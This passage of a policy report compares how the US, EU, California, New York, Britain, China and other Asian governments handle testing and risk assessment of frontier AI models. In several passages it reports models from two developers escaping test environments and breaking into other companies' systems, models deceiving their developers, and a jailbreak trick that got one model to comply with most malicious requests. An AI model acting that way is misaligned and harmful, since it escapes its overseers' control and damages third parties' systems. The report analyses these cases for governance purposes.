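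The American center also has problems with money and independence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It had no permanent director in November 2026, after one director lost the job within days and his replacement resigned within months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers there. Some critics worried that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

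Britain has the larger institute but depends on models from abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before the British institute tested them. The reason given was that both companies are American. A voluntary arrangement with a foreign developer can therefore depend on the developer's home government as well as the developer.

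### The American framework of August 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system for testing models' hacking abilities. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes three things a developer can do:

1. It can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency, decides this using a classified set of tests.
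2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems, such as those of banks or hospitals.

The order also forbids using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days of access, and some in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

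Officials finished the framework at the start of August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official who announced it would not immediately explain what the tests measured or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The thresholds are classified. The framework is not, but an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

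Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended briefings. It covers closed models, which users can't download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework does not clearly define either condition. The framework requires secure storage and detailed logs during the review, and limits access to the model by the company's own employees.

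The company with six weeks until release could face a delay. Officials reportedly want models as close to ready for launch as possible, so the company would first have to finish most of its own tests and safeguards. If that took three of the six weeks, a full 30-day review would push the release back by at least nine days. Its staff might also be unable to use the model freely in the meantime.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This spares small developers the delay, but it leaves out Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models worry US officials. Nolan also reports an argument that the exclusion could hurt companies that make open models, because customers might prefer a closed model that the government appears to have approved.

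Secrecy makes it hard to say how widely companies have adopted the framework. Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. But the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the companies agreed in private. Without a public list of signatories, outsiders can't confirm that any company has signed.

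There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published test of hacking ability could show attackers which methods work, and developers could train their models to pass it. These reasons apply more to the test questions than to the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. Without revealing any test questions, the NSA could adopt the paper's two proposals, which are to add assessors from federally funded research centers and to have officials publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The research centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money.

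### Can a company really say no?

The US government has shown that it can interrupt access to a model without a licensing law. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, it used export controls to ban people who were not US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day.

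On 26 June the company announced that the government had let it reopen Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. Four days later, officials lifted the restrictions on both models (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group at first, reportedly at the government's request.

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for their lists of trusted partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. Conner describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

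The export ban showed that the government could stop a release, but it came before the framework existed, and nobody has publicly shown that refusing the new review leads to a ban. Still, a company that has just seen a rival lose access to its customers for more than two weeks has a strong reason to cooperate. In practice, the framework is probably somewhere between voluntary and mandatory.

Developers also have more ordinary reasons to agree. Government specialists may know about attack methods that companies have never seen, and some of that knowledge is classified. A test might also catch a flaw before it causes an expensive accident. OpenAI seems to value the help, since it has asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support.

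The government's goodwill matters to companies that want to sell to it or avoid its anger. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, making it the first American company to receive that label. The two were still in court in July.

Companies may also hope that cooperation will make a strict law less likely. The industry's efforts to shorten the review fit this explanation, because a company can accept 30 days more easily than 90. But avoiding a law can't be the only motive, because OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A company that already accepts testing might well prefer a law, because its rivals would then have to accept testing too.

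### Standards for managing AI

Thousands of organisations that will never train a frontier model still need a way to manage AI. A bank might buy a chatbot and want to know who should check its answers and who can switch it off. The two best-known general guides are the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which followed that December.

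NIST's framework divides the work into four functions. "Govern" means assigning responsibility and setting policies, and "map" means working out where the system will be used and whom it could harm. "Measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to deal with first and how. An organization can use as much or as little of the framework as it likes. It doesn't have to register, and NIST doesn't certify the result, so nobody has a reliable count of the framework's users in any country.

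ISO/IEC 42001 requires similar practices, but an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Amazon's cloud business obtained one for several of its AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Both used the audit firm Schellman, whose chief executive later criticised the White House accord for not specifying who may audit.

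Some buyers have begun to ask for the certificate. Microsoft, for instance, has required it of certain suppliers that provide AI systems for sensitive uses, much as Ford spread environmental certification among its suppliers. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies another reason to use these guides. Under it, a company accused of misusing AI may have a defence if it discovered the problem itself and was substantially following NIST's framework or a similar one. There is much less evidence that insurers or public purchasers regularly insist on either guide.

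A certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system in a defined part of a company, not that any model is safe. Like the environmental standard ISO 14001, the standard behind the certificate sets no limits on results, such as how much help a model may give to a hacker, and the auditor does not have to test for them. If a company gets its certificate in March and releases a much more capable model in June, the certificate is still valid, although the auditor has never seen the new model.

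This is less of a problem for most companies than it sounds, because a bank that buys a chatbot, for example, can do a lot of good by keeping records and naming someone to handle complaints. The certificate becomes misleading when a customer or politician treats it as evidence about severe risks from a frontier model, because it was not designed to assess those risks.

### Cost, visibility and gatekeepers

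| | Model and system cards | Government testing in the United States | Management standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 16 companies promised the White House public reports | Five developers have announced agreements with CAISSI | No public pledge is needed |
| Published | Usually, though sometimes weeks late | The center has stopped publishing its reports, and the August framework is unpublished | The certificate is public, but usually not the auditor's report |
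| Carried out | Readers rely mostly on the company's account | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | An ISO auditor samples records and interviews staff |
| Checked by outsiders | Some cards include outsiders' test results | Government specialists do the testing, but nobody independent reviews their work | Yes for ISO, no for NIST |
| Cost to the developer | Low for a short card, higher if it needs new tests | Staff time, possible delay and restricted use of the model | Staff time, plus audit fees for ISO |
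| Gatekeeper | None until recent laws | The US government, informally | Some corporate customers |

Documentation spread furthest partly because it costs little and its absence is easy to notice. A company has often run most of the tests already, and a journalist can notice within an hour that a model card is missing. But a company can save money by testing less thoroughly, and it takes an expert to notice that. The sections that developers on Hugging Face most often left empty fit this pattern.

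Government testing costs more and the public sees almost none of it, so public reputation probably doesn't sustain it. The few companies involved deal directly with a government that can help or hurt them. This may keep the leading American developers cooperating, but it is of little use to a small country whose government can't do either. Management standards spread through contracts and will probably reach many more companies than the other two practices, including some whose AI poses little danger.

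### A self-regulator for AI?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new body to test frontier models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, which would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

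FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its member firms. It writes rules, inspects members and can fine or expel firms that break its rules. An equivalent for AI could hire specialists at industry salaries and update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute. It could also spare companies from preparing for several sets of tests.

A body that AI companies set up on their own would lack FINRA's legal backing. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally can't carry on its business, but an AI company that left a voluntary body could go on selling its models. Antitrust law could also limit how far the body's members may punish one another, as it did for the American chemical companies.

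Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She would add common measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders when a model fails, and a duty to fix the problem. Without these, she warned, evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise".

Other proposals rely less on a central body. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's so they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Elon Musk, who runs the company that owns xAI, wants leading companies, including several from China, to test one another's models. Rivals would have the expertise and motive to look hard for flaws, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Few companies would want to give a competitor an unreleased model.

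A government could give an industry body some of FINRA's power without passing a licensing law, for example by refusing to buy any model the body had not tested. That would matter most to companies with large government contracts. A developer that sells mainly to consumers, or gives its models away, could still ignore it.

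## Why have governments in Asia and Britain taken different paths?

In China, a company must register a public chatbot and pass a security assessment before launching it. In Britain, it can launch the same chatbot without approval, although government scientists may want to test it. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India have made other arrangements. All six governments encourage developers to assess risks, but they disagree about who should have to do it and what should happen to a company that doesn't.

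### China: strict about content, looser about catastrophe

China's main rule, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, dates from August 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, it covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must show regulators that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect people's rights and are reasonably transparent and reliable.

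A national standard from April 2025 turns these aims into tests for 31 kinds of risk. It is formally a recommendation, but it specifies what a security assessment should look for. Under the official guidance that preceded it, from February 2024, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed registration.

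Zhang and colleagues conclude that these rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. For catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes human control, China relies on non-binding documents. One is an official governance framework, updated in September 2025, that mentions both risks. Another comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt a model's development or release.

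The 17 Chinese companies that signed the safety pledge of December 2024 promised to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An updated version, which five more companies signed in July 2025, also calls for assessing misuse in "frontier fields".

Outsiders know little about whether the companies have kept these promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but has not disclosed the results, and none of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul published the framework it had promised. In one outside evaluation, a government-affiliated institute tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two high risk.

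### South Korea and Japan: two laws, five months apart

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places a separate duty on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. These developers have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a way to respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Few models are trained with that much computation, and the government's decree adds further conditions, so officials expected the duty to cover few or none at first.

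If a company neglects this duty, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem, and can impose one of the law's small fines only if the company ignores the order. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Amazon's cloud business has praised this approach of putting guidance before punishment as an example for other countries, according to the Korean news report *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). Amazon sells AI services in South Korea, so it has an interest in gentle enforcement.

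Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that six months after the law took effect, companies were still concerned about how to judge which systems count as "high-impact". In August the government added national ethics principles, with three core values and seven guidelines. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) quotes experts who described the principles as closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules. There are no fines yet, and large-model assessments go to the ministry rather than the public, so outsiders have little evidence of who complies.

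Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, five months after South Korea's parliament voted for its own law. Under the Act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate serious cases and give advice, but there are no penalties. Two ministries set out more detailed expectations in the 2024 AI Guidelines for Business, including that developers should assess and reduce risks. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes guides to evaluation and red-teaming, but companies don't need its approval to release a model. Much of the public evidence about what Japanese companies do comes from their own reports.

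### Singapore and India: tools and guidelines

Singapore's government offers companies free software for testing their AI systems. It introduced AI Verify in 2022 and Project Moonshot, which tests large language models, in 2024. A company runs the tests on its own system and gets a report it can show to customers.

In 2025 Singapore also ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testing firms. It focused on finished applications, such as a tool that summarises medical records. That focus suits a country where most companies build on other developers' models, but testing an application is unlikely to reveal whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

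India tried a much stricter approach in March 2024, when its technology ministry told online platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested models. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks. In guidelines published in November 2025, the ministry advised against a separate AI law for now, relying instead on existing laws, voluntary measures and a new safety institute.

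At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, several developers promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Neither is a promise to assess severe risks, but the language testing could help because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Hindi.

### Britain: good tests and no law

The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, there is still no such law. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

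Britain relies instead on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists. In October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan, 2026). He also confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The statement shows that the voluntary system was working, but that ministers had to negotiate to keep it going.

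In November, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of accidents, or any action if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It also listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to demand access and to halt a release.

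The British government has moved slightly towards legal powers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government proposed amending a cybersecurity bill so it could learn more about how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The power's reach probably depends on the detailed rules.

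Ministers have been clearer that they oppose compulsory testing. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed a law. In *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, Constantin (2026) adds that officials feared the institute could also lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. The government would rather seek common safeguards through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, before it considers a law of its own (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

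| Country | Required by law | Recommended or promised | Who checks | Public evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Registration and security assessment of public services | Tests for catastrophic risks | The internet regulator, for the required part | Lists of registered services, but few results on severe risks |
| South Korea | Risk assessment of the largest models and of "high-impact" systems | Ethics principles | The science ministry | Little so far |
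| Japan | Cooperation with government policy, with no penalties | Risk assessment under business guidelines | Officials can investigate serious cases | Mainly companies' own reports |
| Singapore | No general duty to assess AI risks | Testing with government toolkits | The company or a tester it hires | Examples from pilot projects |
| India | No general duty to assess AI risks | Guidelines and summit promises | No regular outside check | Little |
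| Britain | No duty to test frontier models | Early access for the AI Security Institute | The institute, if the company agrees | Some published test findings |

### A common questionnaire for companies

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, has tried to make companies' voluntary practices comparable across borders. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct, which sets out 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire in which organisations can describe how they follow the code.

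*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's first version, which had 39 questions in seven sections: finding and evaluating risks, managing them and keeping systems secure, publishing information about models, internal governance, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

The table counts the reports in the OECD's public register at the end of November 2026.

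| Country | First round (February to December 2025) | Second round (October and November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

No organisation from Britain, Singapore or China has reported. Chinese companies probably can't report, because only organisations from countries in certain OECD-linked groups are eligible. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company reports from the United States.

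Participation seems to depend heavily on which government is promoting the scheme. Japan started it and supplied more first-round reports than any other country. No French organisation reported until France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of a new version in Paris. Ten then reported within two months. South Korea has a binding law, but its only first-round report came from Fayston Preparatory School, and neither Naver nor Samsung has reported.

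Once again, more organisations have promised to report than have done so. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new questionnaire, but only about 20 had published one by the end of November. Mistral, the French developer that missed the Seoul deadline, was among those that had not. Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again either, more than a year after their last reports.

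### What the reports revealed

Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen covered the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on the company's models. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can later change.

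The reports were even harder to check because most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Many described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores. This was partly because many of the questions asked whether an organisation did something, but not how. Some of the most closely watched developers gave less detail than they could have and pointed readers to documents they had already published.

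Several participants told the OECD that filling in the scheme's questionnaire had clarified who was responsible for what and got their lawyers, engineers and executives talking to one another. The process could therefore improve a company's practices even if nobody outside reads the report. But this evidence comes from companies that chose to take part, which were probably the most likely to find it useful.

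According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because it could punish honesty and discourage others from reporting. The worry is reasonable in a voluntary scheme because no one has checked the reports, so a company that admits a weakness would look worse than one that hides it. But without a way to compare reports, a careful company gets little credit for being better than its rivals. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire had answered it by the time of the review.

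The second version gives model developers, application developers and users of AI different questions, which should make reports from similar organisations easier to compare. The OECD's staff still do not assess the answers. They check only that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links (OECD, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*). An organisation can lose its listing for acting inconsistently with its report, but someone else would have to discover the inconsistency. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of risk reporting by the world's 100 largest companies, considers the second version an improvement but notes that a company could submit a report without naming any AI risk it faces.

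### Testing the explanations

Six countries are too few to measure how much each cause matters, but comparing them in pairs can show whether an explanation fits the evidence and whether it is enough on its own.

Whether a government regulates frontier models may depend partly on whether it has developers in its jurisdiction. China requires DeepSeek, Alibaba and its other leading developers to register, while Singapore, which has no comparable developers, offers tools. Reynolds made a version of this argument when he complained about proposing rules with no one to regulate. However, the United States has no federal law that requires risk assessment, even though it and China are home to nearly all the leading developers. A government with its own developers has more power over them, but also more reason to protect them.

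Britain and China differ in how much they fear losing business or technology. British companies and public services depend on American models, so ministers worry about losing them. China has its own models, and the leading American companies do not offer theirs there. This fear also fits India's retreat in 2024, when the ministry gave way after start-ups and investors complained. South Korea and Singapore are a counterexample. Both depend on trade and compete for AI investment, but only South Korea passed a law with duties for large models. The law's low fines and grace period suggest that the fear may influence how strict a law is more than whether a country has one.

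There is some reason to doubt Britain's fear of losing access. Liam Byrne, who chairs the parliamentary committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, much as it does for other imports. And the American export ban on two Anthropic models in June 2026 affected British users even though Britain had no law. But the White House has asked to see new models before the British institute does, which gives ministers reason to think that access is fragile. A British law might make losing it more likely, but nobody has tested this.

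Administrative capacity probably has more effect on whether a government can enforce a rule than on whether it adopts one. The best evidence that capacity affects adoption comes from China and India. China's internet regulator already had staff and procedures for registering online services, while India was only starting to build its safety institute when it drew up its guidelines. But Britain and South Korea show that expertise and legal duties do not necessarily go together. Britain has one of the world's strongest testing teams but does not require companies to submit to its tests. South Korea's parliament passed its AI law about a month after the country's safety institute opened.

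Existing legal habits explain the contrast between China and Japan well. China has required security assessments since 2018 for online services that could influence public opinion, and its AI rule uses almost the same wording. Japanese ministries have long preferred to advise companies, which tend to comply because they will need the ministry's goodwill later. But South Korea's legal system resembles Japan's in many ways, and its ministries have a similar tradition of informal guidance. Legal habits alone therefore don't explain why South Korea provides for fines and Japan does not.

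The influence of the EU and the United States is easiest to see in South Korea and Britain. South Korea's law borrowed the EU's language of risk, while British ministers cite the danger of losing American models. China's and Japan's choices are harder to explain this way. China's rule took effect a year before the EU's AI Act, so it can't have been based on the Act. Japan trades heavily with Europe and passed its law after the EU had acted, but it did not copy the Act's penalties or adopt similar duties.

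A country's existing rules and its dependence on foreign models together explain the paths of China, Britain and Japan reasonably well. South Korea doesn't follow the expected pattern in three of these comparisons, and domestic politics may explain why. Its legislators merged 19 bills into one law that also supports data centres and small AI companies, so members who mainly wanted to help the industry had a reason to vote for the safety duties too.

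### Can different instruments do the same job?

These differences would matter less if each country reached the same result in its own way. Social scientists call two arrangements functionally equivalent if they look different but do the same job. A licence, a condition set by a buyer and a voluntary test could all keep a dangerous model off the market if someone competent looks for the danger and someone acts on the findings.

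In a related argument about China, Zhang and colleagues show that the safety frameworks of Western companies correspond to the first two phases of China's system for handling emergencies, prevention and early warning. China could therefore reach the same goal through institutions it already uses for earthquakes and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues also see governments converging on such frameworks. But they recommend that China make both the frameworks and tests for catastrophic risks compulsory, which suggests they don't think its present rules are enough.

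Suppose the company with six weeks until release has a model that can help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. In China, an assessment that concentrates on forbidden content might miss this. The British institute's biologists might well find it, but could not stop the release. In South Korea, the company would have to look for the problem only if its model met the conditions for very large models. Japan's guidelines would recommend looking for it. In Singapore, the available tools might not contain the right test. So the British system might be the best at finding the danger despite having no legal force, but the Chinese regulator would have the most power to act if it knew.

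Official descriptions of the systems don't show which of them works, because that depends on the quality of the tests and on how people respond to a bad result. One of the few outside checks suggests that compulsory assessment can leave large gaps. In September 2025 the American government's testing center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

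This does not prove that voluntary American testing works better than Chinese regulation. The testers worked for a rival government, and they ran a downloadable copy of the model without the filters that DeepSeek may use on its own service. The two countries' companies also differ in money and experience. In a fairer comparison, independent testers would make the same attacks on the services available to users in Beijing, Seoul and London, then trace what each regulator or institute did with the findings. Testers could begin with open models, which they can download without a company's permission.

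## What changes when a voluntary practice is written into law?

Companies that missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework faced no obvious consequences. Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to publish one, and the state can seek a fine if they don't. In August 2026, European officials gained the power to fine developers of the most powerful models for not assessing and reducing risks. Legislators in both places based much of these duties on what companies already did or had promised to do, and left many of the details to the companies. New York City found with an earlier law on hiring software that companies can fail to meet a legal duty without anyone being able to prove it.

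### How the EU's code of practice works

The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose AI to document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above a certain amount of training computation, must also test those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act describes these duties in broad terms and does not specify, for example, how much testing is enough.

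The code of practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), this takes less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance.

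Suppose the company with six weeks until release has signed the code, and its model is powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply. The company will already have given its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It has to look for risks in at least four areas: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then tests the model, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and compares the results with limits it set in advance. If a risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Otherwise it sends the AI Office a report on the model, usually by the release date. If something later goes seriously wrong, it has two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the kind of harm.

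A company that had kept its Seoul promise would find most of this familiar. The main difference is that the company no longer judges alone whether it has followed its own framework. It still proposes the limits, but the AI Office can challenge them.

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list was shorter than in December 2025, when it had more than two dozen names. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta publicly refused to sign in 2025 and is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The Act still binds these companies if they offer their models in the EU.

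### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers had to meet these duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, a delay that the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes as time for companies to prepare. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit began this work with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's AI Security Institute has far more specialists but cannot impose fines.

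The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it just for not answering (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). None of the voluntary schemes had anything comparable.

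The hardest case so far concerns the models that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman had said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and pointed out that the Commission could even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

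Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Officials could answer that the escapes show poor risk assessment by companies whose other models are already on sale in Europe. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies, and as of 6 December it had announced no formal case against either.

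Legislators can also postpone a duty after passing it. The EU has delayed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to companies that develop such models and earn more than $500 million a year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50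 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The framework has to explain how the company approaches ten topics, including the abilities it would consider dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks from using its models internally. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. A system card with this information is enough. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use. These summaries stay confidential.

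The most important change in California's law is that a company must comply with its own framework. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked little more than bad publicity. Now the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A large developer also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

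California requires developers to report only some accidents. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without injuring anyone, so on a plain reading, OpenAI might not have had to report this to California unless the models had also deceived the company.

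California legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. They reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some of the incidents that companies must report, and removed assessments of internal use from public view, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Earlier versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would also have required companies to describe their testing "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to have an independent auditor check each year whether they had followed their own protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

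### What New York adds

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York followed within three months, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She had agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

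The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also sets up an office within New York's financial regulator to assess large developers and publish a report every year. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's legislature had passed a much tougher version in June 2025 that would have barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the ban and cut the fines. The final law looks like policy diffusion in the strict sense, because it openly draws on California's text. The governor and the industry also shared a reason to want similar laws, since a company would rather prepare one framework than two. Learning is a less likely explanation,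 because SB 53 had not taken effect when Hochul signed, so New York had no results to learn from.

### Which duties are new?

| Duty | Earlier voluntary practice | What the law or code added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Several developers had done so since 2023, and 20 promised to | In California, large developers must also follow it |
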